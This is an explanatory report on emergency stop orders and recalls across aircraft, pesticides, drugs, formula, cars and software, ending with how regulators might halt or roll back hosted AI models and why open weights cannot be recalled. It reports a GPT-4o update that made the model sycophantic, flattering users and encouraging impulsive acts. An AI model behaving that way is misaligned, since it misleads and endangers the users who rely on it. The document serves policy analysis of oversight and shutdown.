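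The EPA suspended AMVAC's registration in August 2023 over missing data and lifted the suspension that November, after the company supplied enough of them. The 2024 suspension, the EPA's first use of this emergency power in almost 40 years, could not be lifted in a similar way because it concerned the chemical itself. The EPA estimated that some pregnant workers were exposed to 4 to 20 times the level it considered safe for a fetus. Treated fields could stay dangerous for 25 days or more, but product labels generally required workers to stay out for only 12 hours. The EPA asked the Agriculture Department what growers could use instead and concluded that no practical restriction would make the product safe. AMVAC gave up its registrations, and the EPA cancelled them in October.

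The equivalent power over medicines is used even more rarely. In July 1977 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a dangerous buildup of lactic acid in the blood. Estimates of how often this happened ranged from 0.25 to 4 cases a year per thousand patients, and about half the cases were fatal. With more than 300,000 Americans taking the drug, that implied between about 40 and 600 deaths a year.

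Califano gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, because stopping a diabetes drug overnight is also dangerous. At the estimated death rates, about 10 to 150 people could have died in those 90 days, though the number would have been lower as patients switched. A group of doctors and patients sued to keep the drug, and a federal judge let the suspension stand. The FDA formally withdrew its approval in November 1978.

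### What makes an order easy or hard to lift

| Product | Cause when use resumed | What cleared it | Time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | Maintenance method that cracked the engine mounting | Ban on the method, regular inspections | 37 days |
| 787, 2013 | Unknown | Redesigned battery in a steel box | About 3 months |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | MCAS relying on one sensor | New software, rewiring, simulator training | 20 months |
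| 737-9, 2024 | Missing bolts | Inspection of each aircraft | 18 days |
| DCPA, 2024 | Toxic to fetuses | Nothing | Permanent |
| Phenformin, 1977 | Lactic acid buildup | Nothing | Permanent |

Knowing the cause of a failure helps lift a stop mainly because it limits what a regulator has to check. On the 737-9, that was one panel and its fastenings. The cause of the MAX crashes was also fairly clear within weeks, but the fix changed software that controlled the aircraft in flight, so regulators had to check how it behaved in combination with other faults. The 787 could return without a known cause because its steel box would contain a battery fire however it started. For DCPA and phenformin, the cause was the substance itself, and knowing that made a return less likely.

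A test helps lift a stop if it gives a clear result and can be run one unit at a time. In the 2024 grounding, airlines returned each 737-9 to service as it passed inspection, and thousands of mechanics shared the work. In the 2019 MAX grounding, inspecting a single plane could not have cleared it while all of them shared the faulty design.

An official also has to accept responsibility for lifting the order. An official who clears a product too early may have to answer for deaths, while the harm from clearing it too late falls mostly on the company and its customers. Dickson could point to an independent board, foreign regulators and about 230 public submissions. Those reviews took time, but they made it easier for him to lift the order. After 346 deaths, few people abroad would have trusted a decision based only on assurances from Boeing and the FAA office that first approved the aircraft.

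### When stopping a product causes harm

The clearest recent example of a stop that hurt the public is Abbott's shutdown of its infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan. In February 2022, without a formal order, Abbott recalled powdered formula made at the plant and stopped production there. The FDA was investigating infections with *Cronobacter*, a dangerous bacterium, in four babies who had drunk formula from the plant, two of whom had died. Inspectors found the bacterium in the plant, but its genetic profile did not match the samples available from the babies, and Abbott denied that its formula had made them ill.

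Abbott's Sturgis plant made about a fifth of American formula. Shelves were already thinner than usual because of the pandemic, and strict import rules kept out most foreign brands. According to the retail tracker Datasembly, 43% of formula products were out of stock in the week ending 8 May, and more than 70% were by the end of the month. Another tracker, IRI, estimated closer to a fifth in May, so the national shortage may have been milder than was widely reported. Children who depended on Abbott's specialized formulas, for severe allergies or metabolic disorders, often had no substitute. Hospitals in Tennessee and South Carolina reported admitting at least six children for problems linked to the shortage. In a University of California, Davis survey, nearly half of the parents who used formula said they had resorted to at least one unsafe practice, such as watering it down. The respondents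 were not a random sample, so the national share may have been lower.

Nobody can say whether closing Abbott's formula plant prevented more illness than it caused. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, told Congress the agency had known the closure would cause supply problems but saw no alternative because of conditions inside the plant. In May, Abbott agreed to a court-supervised plan of cleaning, testing and outside review. It restarted the plant on 4 June, but a storm flooded it less than two weeks later. During the closure, the government flew in foreign formula and the FDA relaxed its import rules. The agency also let Abbott release some held-back specialized formula for children whose doctors judged that going without it was more dangerous.

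ByHeart recalled every can of its infant formula in 2025 without causing a comparable shortage, because it had about 1% of the market. Airlines likewise managed without the MAX in 2019 mostly by flying other aircraft, although they cancelled thousands of flights.

Some laws require officials to consider shortages before they act. Since 2012 the FDA has had to compare the risk to patients from a shortage of a life-saving drug with the risk from the violation before it takes enforcement action. It can skip the comparison if there is an imminent risk of serious harm. For devices already in patients' homes, such as the Philips breathing machines recalled in 2021, each patient and doctor may have to decide whether to keep using them. The FAA's emergency statute does not require a similar comparison, and the MAX order did not discuss the disruption to passengers.

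### Stopping a service that other systems depend on

A hosted AI model used by thousands of other firms resembles the Sturgis plant more than the 737-9. An order against the model would stop the clinic's booking assistant and everything else built on it. Inspecting those products one by one cannot resolve a fault in the model, because they all share it. A regulator could still allow particular uses, as the FDA did with specialized formula. For example, it might let the booking assistant keep arranging appointments while the model's answers to medical questions remain blocked.

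An order halting an AI system could adapt the MAX order's rule for aircraft in flight by barring new tasks immediately and giving running ones a short time to reach a safe stopping point. Without that time, a program that is halfway through moving patient records between two databases may leave both unusable when the model stops responding. Allowing extra time would be a bad idea if the running tasks were themselves the danger, as in a cyberattack. The developer and investigators would also need continued access to the model to find the fault, much as Boeing could fly the MAX for testing.

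A return test is harder to write for the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 50,000 conversations. If the regulator demanded a tenfold improvement, to 1 in 500,000, testers would need about 1.5 million realistic conversations without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the chatbot met the standard. Filters that block medical questions, regardless of how the model would have answered, might be quicker to check, just as the 787's steel box was easier to approve than an explanation of the fires.

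The cost of a halt would depend largely on what firms could switch to. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines could still fly older 737s. An AI provider that keeps the previous version of its model running can roll customers back to it, as long as that version doesn't have the same fault. If the provider has retired the old version, its customers must move to a competitor, which may not have enough computers to serve them all that day. Before issuing the order, regulators would need to find out which users have no substitute, and the provider's customer list may not show them.

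## How are recalls enforced, and how many products actually leave use?

Officials have to check whether a company is carrying out a recall, because announcing one does not by itself remove products from shops or homes. They depend heavily on the company's own figures.

A carmaker must write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect. If no repair is ready by then, it sends an interim notice and writes again when one is. For two years it reports each quarter how many vehicles it has fixed, and for three more years it reports annually. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) that it cannot verify these numbers, or the numbers of cars that manufacturers deduct as scrapped, stolen or exported.

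A company that agrees to a recall with the CPSC signs a corrective action plan. Under the usual terms, which officials described at the CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), the company stops sales, notifies retailers and any buyers it can identify, and offers a refund, repair or replacement. The CPSC asks retailers to block the product at the register and set their stock aside, and it wants returned units destroyed so that nobody resells them.

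The company then files a monthly progress report. CPSC staff also make effectiveness checks, each a single shop visit, call or email to a buyer, or online search. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that both were patchy for recalls closed between 2016 and 2020. A quarter of companies had filed fewer than half of their monthly reports, and one report covered ten months. The CPSC made an average of 8.6 checks per recall, and the number depended little on how dangerous the product was. It made 20 checks on a recall of 1,807 units with two reported injuries, but 15 on a more hazardous product with 217,633 units and 115 injuries. It made none on a recall of 317,282 units with 27 injuries.

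If inspectors visited 15 randomly chosen shops and found none selling a recalled product, up to 18% of shops nationwide could still be selling it, at 95% confidence. The CPSC now aims to follow up on overdue progress reports within 21 days in 95% of cases, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

### Penalties, seizures and refused imports

The CPSC can seek penalties from companies that sell recalled goods, as it did from Peloton, but large fines are uncommon. It collected a total of $13.3 million in civil penalties and fines in fiscal 2025, according to its *Agency Financial Report* (2026), less than Johnson Health Tech alone agreed to pay over its treadmills. The money goes to the Treasury, so the agency can't spend it on inspections. Online sellers usually only lose the listing. In 2025 the CPSC issued more than 88,250 takedown notices for recalled and illegal products on online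 marketplaces.

Regulators can also penalize carmakers for handling recalls badly. In July 2015 NHTSA imposed a penalty of up to $105 million on Fiat Chrysler over its handling of 23 recalls, which covered more than 11 million vehicles. The company also had to offer to buy back some trucks with defective suspension parts.

Officials can stop goods more easily while they are still in bulk. An FDA inspector who finds dangerous food in a warehouse can detain it for up to 30 days while government lawyers ask a court to seize it. At the border, the CPSC uses import data to pick risky shipments and tests samples from them. Customs officers can refuse entry to a product that breaks a safety rule or has a dangerous defect, and the importer must then destroy it unless officials allow its export.

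### What a completion rate counts

A recall's completion rate is the share of recalled units that have been fixed, returned or destroyed. Regulators calculate it in different ways, and the choice of denominator can change the result greatly.

To calculate a recall's completion rate, NHTSA adds the vehicles that dealers repaired or found sound on inspection to those returned to inventory. It divides that total by the number recalled, excluding vehicles that were exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. If dealers repair 60,000 of 100,000 recalled cars and another 10,000 have been scrapped, the rate is 67%, although only 60% of the recalled cars were repaired.

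The average completion rate across recalls depends on how much weight each recall gets. Fiat Chrysler fixed every vehicle in a 2020 recall of about 700 and 86% in another of about 3,000. The average of the two rates is 93%, but only 89% of the vehicles in the two recalls combined were fixed. NHTSA uses the combined share, so a few huge recalls can dominate a year's figure.

The CPSC's version, the correction rate, counts only units for which someone used the company's remedy. GAO pointed out that when a parent throws a recalled fast-food toy in the trash, the hazard is gone but the toy counts as uncorrected. The rate can also overstate how many products were fixed. If the remedy is a repair kit, the CPSC knows how many people asked for one but not how many installed it.

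For the 2017 workshop, CPSC analysts calculated the share of distributed units that were corrected in 865 defect cases closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The rate was about 6% for products in consumers' hands and, in fiscal 2016, around 90% for those still with the manufacturer. Rates for distributors and retailers were also far higher than for consumers, though the analysts gave no separate figure for retailers.

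Suppose a company recalls 100,000 space heaters, with 30,000 still in shops and 70,000 in homes. If the correction rate is 90% in shops, the same as for manufacturers, and 6% in homes, the recall corrects 27,000 heaters in shops and 4,200 in homes. That makes 31,200 heaters, or 31% of the total, and leaves 65,800 of those in homes unaccounted for.

If the company also had 100,000 unsold heaters in its warehouse and recovered 90,000 of them, the overall rate would rise to 61% even if no more households responded. That helps explain how the CPSC could report a 65% correction rate across all levels when only 6% of the goods in homes were corrected. If 90% of unsold units were corrected, about 70% of the recalled units would have to be unsold to produce that overall rate.

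Many of the 70,000 heaters would also have broken or gone to the dump before the recall. At the workshop Chuck Samuels, a lawyer at the firm Mintz Levin, told the CPSC that it was using the wrong metric and should count products still in use. If 30,000 of the heaters had already gone, and 10,000 more owners threw theirs away on hearing the news, the same recall would produce four different rates:

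| Units counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All recalled units | 31,200 of 100,000 | 31% |
| Units sold to households | 4,200 of 70,000 | 6% |
| Units still in use when the recall began | 4,200 of 40,000 | 11% |
| Units still in use, counting those thrown away | 14,200 of 40,000 | 36% |

The last figure is closest to what a safety official wants to know, but the CPSC would have to survey owners to get it. The CPSC's older *Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(e) Recall Notification Effectiveness* gives a partial answer. In the 32 recalls it covered, about 25% of the people believed to be using the products contacted the company, though some of them may only have asked a question.

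### How many products come back

NHTSA has the best data. Its 2025 report covers 3,297 recalls of cars, SUVs, minivans and light trucks issued between 2010 and 2022, and measures repairs as of the fifth quarterly report after the repair became available. By then the major manufacturers had fixed 61% of their recalled vehicles. Annual figures ranged from 52% for 2015 to 69% for 2022.

Completion depends most on a vehicle's age. Manufacturers report one total per recall, so NHTSA classifies each recall by its oldest vehicle. For recalls issued from 2018 to 2022, the completion rate was 84% when that vehicle was no more than three years old. The same table gives 34% for ages four to nine and 63% for ten years and over, but those two labels are almost certainly swapped, because the agency's model-year figures and its own text show completion falling with age. Newer cars are repaired more often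 because they go back to dealers for warranty work and the dealers still have the owners' addresses.

NHTSA lists completion rates by manufacturer but not by type of vehicle. Over the same five years, they ranged from 49% for BMW to more than 80% for Subaru, but NHTSA warns against treating this as a ranking because the companies recalled different things. Completion is also lower when repairs are delayed. About 80% of vehicles were fixed when owners could get the repair within 60 days of the defect report, compared with about 50% when they had to wait a year. An NHTSA model based on the vehicle's age, the manufacturer and the delay predicted the completion rate to within ten percentage points for 61% of recalls. Much of the variation therefore comes from things the agency can't observe, such as how dangerous the owner thinks the fault is.

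Household goods do much worse, and even the 6% figure may be too high. The CPSC analyzed only closed cases, and the safety group Kids In Danger noted in *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017) that the agency tends to keep a case open when returns are poor. Buyers took up the remedy for 4% of products costing less than $20 and about 32% of those costing $10,000 or more. Products that staff had rated as higher risks had lower correction rates than low-hazard ones. In three of the cases, someone died after the recall announcement.

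The newest figures come from Kids In Danger's *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024). The group asked for progress reports on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022 and got 34 with at least nine months of usable data. On average, companies had recovered 46% of all units and 22% of those in consumers' hands. One recall of baby bottles reached 100%, and two others, of pajamas and toy skateboard ramps, reached zero. Another 23 reports came with redactions under section 6(b), which restricts what the CPSC may publish about a company.

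The rise from 6% to 22% is probably not a real improvement. Kids In Danger appears to have given each recall equal weight, while the CPSC's figures seem to be weighted by units. In the CPSC data, a single recall of 1.6 million products cut the rate for the $1,000 to $4,999 price band from about 33% to 15%. The 34 usable reports may also come from better-organized companies. The CPSC's target for its "recall response rate" is 43% in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, but readers can infer little from that rate about products in homes unless the agency also publishes how much of the recalled stock was unsold.

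The European Commission's consumer research suggests that about a third of people in the EU go on using a dangerous product after seeing a recall notice. These people need a reason to act, or something that stops them using the product, rather than better publicity.

### Takata airbags in the United States and Australia

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with a propellant that could explode too violently and throw metal fragments at people in the car. The defect affected an estimated 100 million vehicles worldwide. By the end of Australia's recall, it had been linked to 33 deaths and more than 350 serious injuries.

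American carmakers could not get enough replacement airbag inflators, so in November 2015 NHTSA set up its first Coordinated Remedy Program to decide which cars should get them first. Older cars and those exposed to long periods of heat and humidity got priority because their inflators were more likely to rupture. NHTSA also set deadlines for manufacturers to have parts available and to complete repairs. In November 2018 the independent monitor of the recalls reported that about 16.7 million of some 50 million recalled inflators still needed replacing, so about two thirds were done.

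Some manufacturers did far worse at the start. By the fifth quarter, Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12% of its cars in Takata recalls, compared with 70% in its other recalls. NHTSA says completion has improved significantly since 2018, and credits the program's requirements and much more outreach and incentives for owners. The cars still unrepaired were mostly old, with an average model year of 2007.

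Australia had also started with voluntary recalls. In February 2018 its government made the recall compulsory and gave manufacturers until 31 December 2020 to account for every affected vehicle. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), published progress figures each quarter. It reported that manufacturers had replaced the airbags in 69% of the vehicles by the end of March 2019, close to the American figure a few months earlier. By June 2020 the figure was 87.8%, according to CarExpert's *ACCC*.

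ACCC's *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall* gives the result as 99.9% of 3.06 million vehicles. That total includes about 312,000 vehicles that the ACCC deemed complete although nobody had replaced their airbags. Of these, 118,020 were written off or stolen, 94,927 had been unregistered for more than two years, 40,741 had owners whom the manufacturer could not contact, and 58,198 had owners who did not respond. The result therefore depends on what counts as finished:

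| How the unreplaced vehicles are treated | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| All stay in the total as unfinished | 90% |
| Written-off and stolen vehicles left out | 93% |
| Long-unregistered vehicles left out too | 96% |
| Vehicles with uncontactable owners left out too | 98% |
| All counted as complete, as the ACCC did | 99.9% |

NHTSA's formula would give Australia a completion rate between 93% and 98%, depending on which vehicles the agency accepted as unavailable. That is still very high for a recall that included many old cars.

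Australia enforced its airbag recall through both manufacturers and vehicle registration. Manufacturers had to try repeatedly to contact owners through different channels before they could count an unrepaired vehicle as complete, and they must still replace the airbag if the owner comes forward later. State and territory governments could refuse or cancel the registration of a car with a faulty airbag, making it illegal to drive on public roads. The ACCC also worked with them to keep deregistered cars off the road until there was proof of a new airbag.

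The states adopted these sanctions at different times, which allows a rough test of their effect. In mid-2019 Victoria was the only state or territory that had not changed its law to block registration. It also had the lowest completion rate, at 80.2%, while Queensland had the highest, at 87.75%. GoAuto (2019) attributed Victoria's result partly to the missing law. The 7.5-point gap is probably an upper limit on the sanction's effect by then, because it compares Victoria with the best-performing state and the states differed in other ways.

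The comparison with the United States can't show how much compulsion added. When Australia issued its order, carmakers had already replaced airbags in about 1.7 million of the 2.7 million cars then under voluntary recall. The American recall was many times larger and faced the worst of the parts shortage, while Australia's final push came after supply had improved. The compulsory order and the registration sanctions also overlapped, so the sanctions may have produced much of the effect. Australians had also heard a lot about the danger after a driver in Sydney died in July 2017.

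### Philips and ByHeart

In June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled millions of breathing machines, most of them used at home for sleep apnea. Foam inside the machines could break down, and users might inhale particles or chemicals from it. Philips asked owners to register online for a repair or replacement. Many patients had received their machines from an equipment supplier, so the company often did not know who they were.

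On 10 March 2022, almost nine months later, the FDA found that Philips's efforts to notify people had been inadequate. Patients and suppliers were still telling the agency that they had not known about the recall. The FDA ordered the company to notify all users, suppliers and prescribing doctors within 45 days. The order required only notice, so it is consistent with GAO's finding that the FDA ordered no device recalls in those years.

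The order could be used to warn patients about the danger, but not to supply replacement machines. In May 2022 the FDA proposed a further order that would have required a plan to repair, replace or refund the devices. In April 2024, nearly three years after the recall began, a federal court approved an agreement that restricted Philips's US production and sale of new machines until it met certain conditions.

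The recall of ByHeart infant formula failed in shops, where recalls usually work best. The number of locations where investigators found recalled formula was about 4% of the number of store checks they made. This is not a national rate, because inspectors did not pick stores at random and may have visited some more than once. It would be a good result for most household products, but not for formula linked to infant botulism.

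Blocking a barcode, as Target did, should stop a sale at the register, but someone still has to take the cans off the shelf. The FDA sent warning letters to retailers a month after the full recall. Such letters require an explanation but carry no fine.

### What brings more products back

The strongest evidence is for contacting buyers directly. In the CPSC's 2017 data, about 50% of consumers used the remedy when the company could write to, email or phone virtually all of its buyers, compared with 6% when it relied on a press release. Direct contact may not explain the whole gap, because companies that know all their customers tend to sell online or sell expensive equipment, and their customers might have responded better anyway. Two of the best results came from recalls of devices that people use to summon help in an emergency. The makers had every customer's details, and the customers had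 an obvious reason to want a working device.

Product registration lets more companies contact buyers directly about a recall. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) lists suggestions from manufacturers, retailers and consumer groups, including QR codes and an option to register at the checkout. The EU's general product safety regulation requires companies to notify every affected buyer they can identify. Companies that run a registration system or loyalty program must also let customers leave contact details that will be used only for safety.

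The remedy also has to be worth the effort of claiming it. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) attributes low returns partly to companies that make people request a shipping label for a cheap item or take a dangerous one back to the shop. CPSC data from 2017 show that people responded better when they could choose among remedies, and the EU regulation now generally requires companies to offer at least two. An unconditional refund like Amazon's can be too easy to claim, because buyers get the money whether or not they throw the product away. A company could ask for a photograph of the destroyed product before paying, which takes a buyer a minute and lets the regulator count how many products were destroyed.

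Taking away the right to use a product works on people who would ignore a recall letter, but only if users have to pass a checkpoint. Car owners must renew their registration, and airlines need a certificate to fly. Space heaters and cribs have no such checkpoint, so once one is in a home, the CPSC can only ask the owner to stop using it.

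## What changes when the product is software or an AI model?

If a product connects to the internet, its maker may be able to repair it, restrict it or switch it off without the owner's help. This avoids the biggest weakness of ordinary recalls, which is that some owners never respond to the notice. But a remote recall can reach almost every unit without removing the danger, because the new software may not fix the fault.

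### Disabling a phone over the network

Samsung ended production of the Galaxy Note 7 in October 2016 because its batteries could overheat and catch fire. Fortune (2016) reported that 93% of American owners had returned their phones by early December. Samsung announced that an update, starting on 19 December, would stop the remaining phones from charging and from working as mobile devices.

Samsung needed the wireless carriers to deliver the update. Verizon, the largest American carrier, refused at first because some customers had no other phone to switch to. It agreed within a week (Pressman, 2016, *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*) but held the update back until 5 January 2017. Verizon (2016) said it wanted customers to be able to reach family and emergency services during the holidays. The delay kept phones that could catch fire working for another 17 days, but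 disabling them sooner could have left some customers unable to call an ambulance.

Samsung and the carriers chose different measures elsewhere. In Britain the update capped charging at 30% of the battery's capacity, and in New Zealand the carriers cut off service to the phone, according to Infopackets' *Samsung Note 7 to be Disabled Remotely*. The British update still let owners make emergency calls but gave them a strong reason to return the phone.

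### Tesla's Autopilot update

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, over Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It sent out a software update with stricter checks on drivers' attention, larger warnings and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

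Tesla had updated 98.4% of the recalled cars by its fifth quarterly report, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The major manufacturers' average at that stage is 61%. By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 98.8%, leaving about 24,000 cars without the update.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall began. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. In five, the driver had accidentally overridden the automatic steering, which switched off while the cruise control kept running.

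NHTSA also tested the update and, with the camera that watches the driver covered, found no difference in when the warnings began before and after it, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). One of the five parts of the remedy was a simpler way to turn on Autopilot, meant to reduce confusion about which functions were running. This part was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers who enabled it could turn it off again, even while moving. A car still counted as repaired if its owner never enabled this part.

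Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because the crash rate could have fallen if people drove the updated cars far enough with Autopilot on. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. Recall completion rates can be calculated without mileage data, so they are much easier to publish than evidence that a repair works.

### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns every car it recalls, so it has no other owners to notify. It can finish a repair before filing the recall. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles over software that predated a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

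Waymo's next recall concerned school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so the recall was already complete on the day it began.

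Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. In a letter held by NHTSA, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's assurance of 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars still on the old software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case that the rollout can't explain. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The remote worker made the error in January, so updating the driving software could not have corrected it.

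In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school bus remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had improved the cars' behavior and had received no citations since March. If Waymo is right, later updates may have fixed a problem that remained after the recall.

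Waymo had a similar experience on freeways. In April and May 2026 at least 13 of its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway driving, resumed it on 25 June and finished updating the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Between 1 October and 9 November its cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, in which nobody was hurt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department, which had suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then left freeways nationwide and filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, while the remedy was still in development, according to Claims Journal's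 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Recall | Units | Share updated | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | 98.8% by the end of 2025 | 20 crashes in updated cars by April 2024 |
| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 100% before filing | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the update |
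| Waymo, construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | 100% before filing | 11 closed-lane incidents in six weeks |

Limiting where the cars may go has been quicker than repairing the software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company barred its whole fleet from places and times with a high risk of flooding while it kept working on a permanent fix. A restriction is also easier to check, because Waymo's location data will show whether any car is on a freeway, whereas no test can cover every way a road crew might lay out its cones.

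The same problem would arise with the chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Suppose its maker sends out an update that halves the error rate. Every user could have it within hours, for a completion rate of 100%, but the chatbot would still give 100 dangerous answers a day, down from 200.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has the longest record of recalls of AI products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. A recall that covered several devices was counted once for each. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

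The first year after clearance accounted for 43.4% of the recalls, about double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route, called 510(k). That route lets a company sell a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without requiring a forward-looking trial on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended.

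Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, later found a weaker link between missing clinical validation and recalls. They followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment for other differences between the devices, the estimated first-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Missing validation may therefore be partly a marker for other risks.

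Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Some "AI recalls" probably concern hardware faults, such as an overheating scanner or a loose part. The data also omit many software repairs, because Lee and colleagues could not count updates that a company did not label as recalls. As a result, a company that quietly replaces a faulty algorithm looks safer in these data than one that reports the fault.

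### Switching off a hosted model

A provider of a hosted model has about as much control over it as Waymo has over its fleet. Large providers keep many copies of the weights loaded, each in the memory of a group of processors, and a routing program sends each request to one copy. To halt the model, engineers remove it from the menus, set the router to reject requests for it, and decide whether tasks already running may finish. They can then unload the weights and use the processors for other work.

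Blocking new requests to a model may take only minutes, but there is usually more than one way to use it. Business customers may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on their own data), and those versions often have separate names. Other customers may have queued large jobs to run overnight, and the provider's own staff may use the model internally. An order has to specify whether it covers each of these uses. The provider will normally keep the weight files, which investigators need and which make it possible to lift the halt later. An inspector therefore can't confirm the halt by checking that the product is gone, and must rely on the provider's logs or send test requests to see whether the model still responds.

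The developer may also not be the only company hosting its model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other developers' models through their own cloud services, with their own accounts, billing and retirement dates. All three offer Anthropic's Claude models, for example. The developer may be unable to shut down a model on these services, much as Samsung could not disable a Verizon customer's phone without Verizon. A regulator would have to send orders to each cloud company or make the developer use whatever rights its contracts give it. Either way, the regulator would need a list of hosts before the emergency. Some AI bills would require developers to be able to shut down every copy they control.

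#### Going back to an earlier version

The best-known rollback is OpenAI's reversal of a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update went out on Friday 25 April 2025. A week later, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, as a stopgap. It started restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had that version back overnight and paying users were due to follow on Tuesday.

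The whole episode took four days, which no recall of a physical product could match. But OpenAI had used the earlier version until three days before, so it was still available and the company knew how it behaved at scale. A version retired a year ago may have no servers assigned to it, and products that firms have since tuned to its successor may work badly with it. Restoring it would also bring back its old security flaws.

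Users may also resist. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the model as a friend they had lost. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and users protested again. Even then, developers could still use the model through the API.

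No regulator was involved in these commercial retirements, but an official who halts a popular model should expect the same pressure, possibly from the people the order is meant to protect. The warmth that GPT-4o's admirers missed was a milder form of the trait that OpenAI had rolled back in April.

#### Products built on the model

When a provider blocks a model, every program that requests it by name gets an error message. Some firms write their software to switch automatically to another model. Other software, such as a small clinic's booking assistant, stops working until a programmer changes it.

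The provider could avoid the errors by sending those requests to a different model under the old name. The booking assistant would keep running, but the firm that sells it would be selling something it had never tested. For a product that reads X-rays, an unannounced substitute could be more dangerous than an outage. Business customers would need notice of the switch and a choice about whether to accept it, which takes time that an emergency order may not allow.

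A halt also does nothing about what the model has already produced. If the model wrote code with security holes, that code keeps running in the products of firms that used it. Removing it would require a second recall by companies that may not have recorded which lines the model wrote.

### Why nobody can retrieve open weights

A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer and has no built-in channel for updates, so the developer cannot disable or replace it. A safer new version helps only people who choose to install it. Anyone with the model's files can also remove its safeguards through further training. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that once an open model is released, policymakers may have no way to fix the problem.

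Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in October 2022, is the clearest case. Its developers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel thought that the images probably influenced the model, but that it could also produce abuse material by combining what it had learned about children and about adult pornography. He recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had safety measures.

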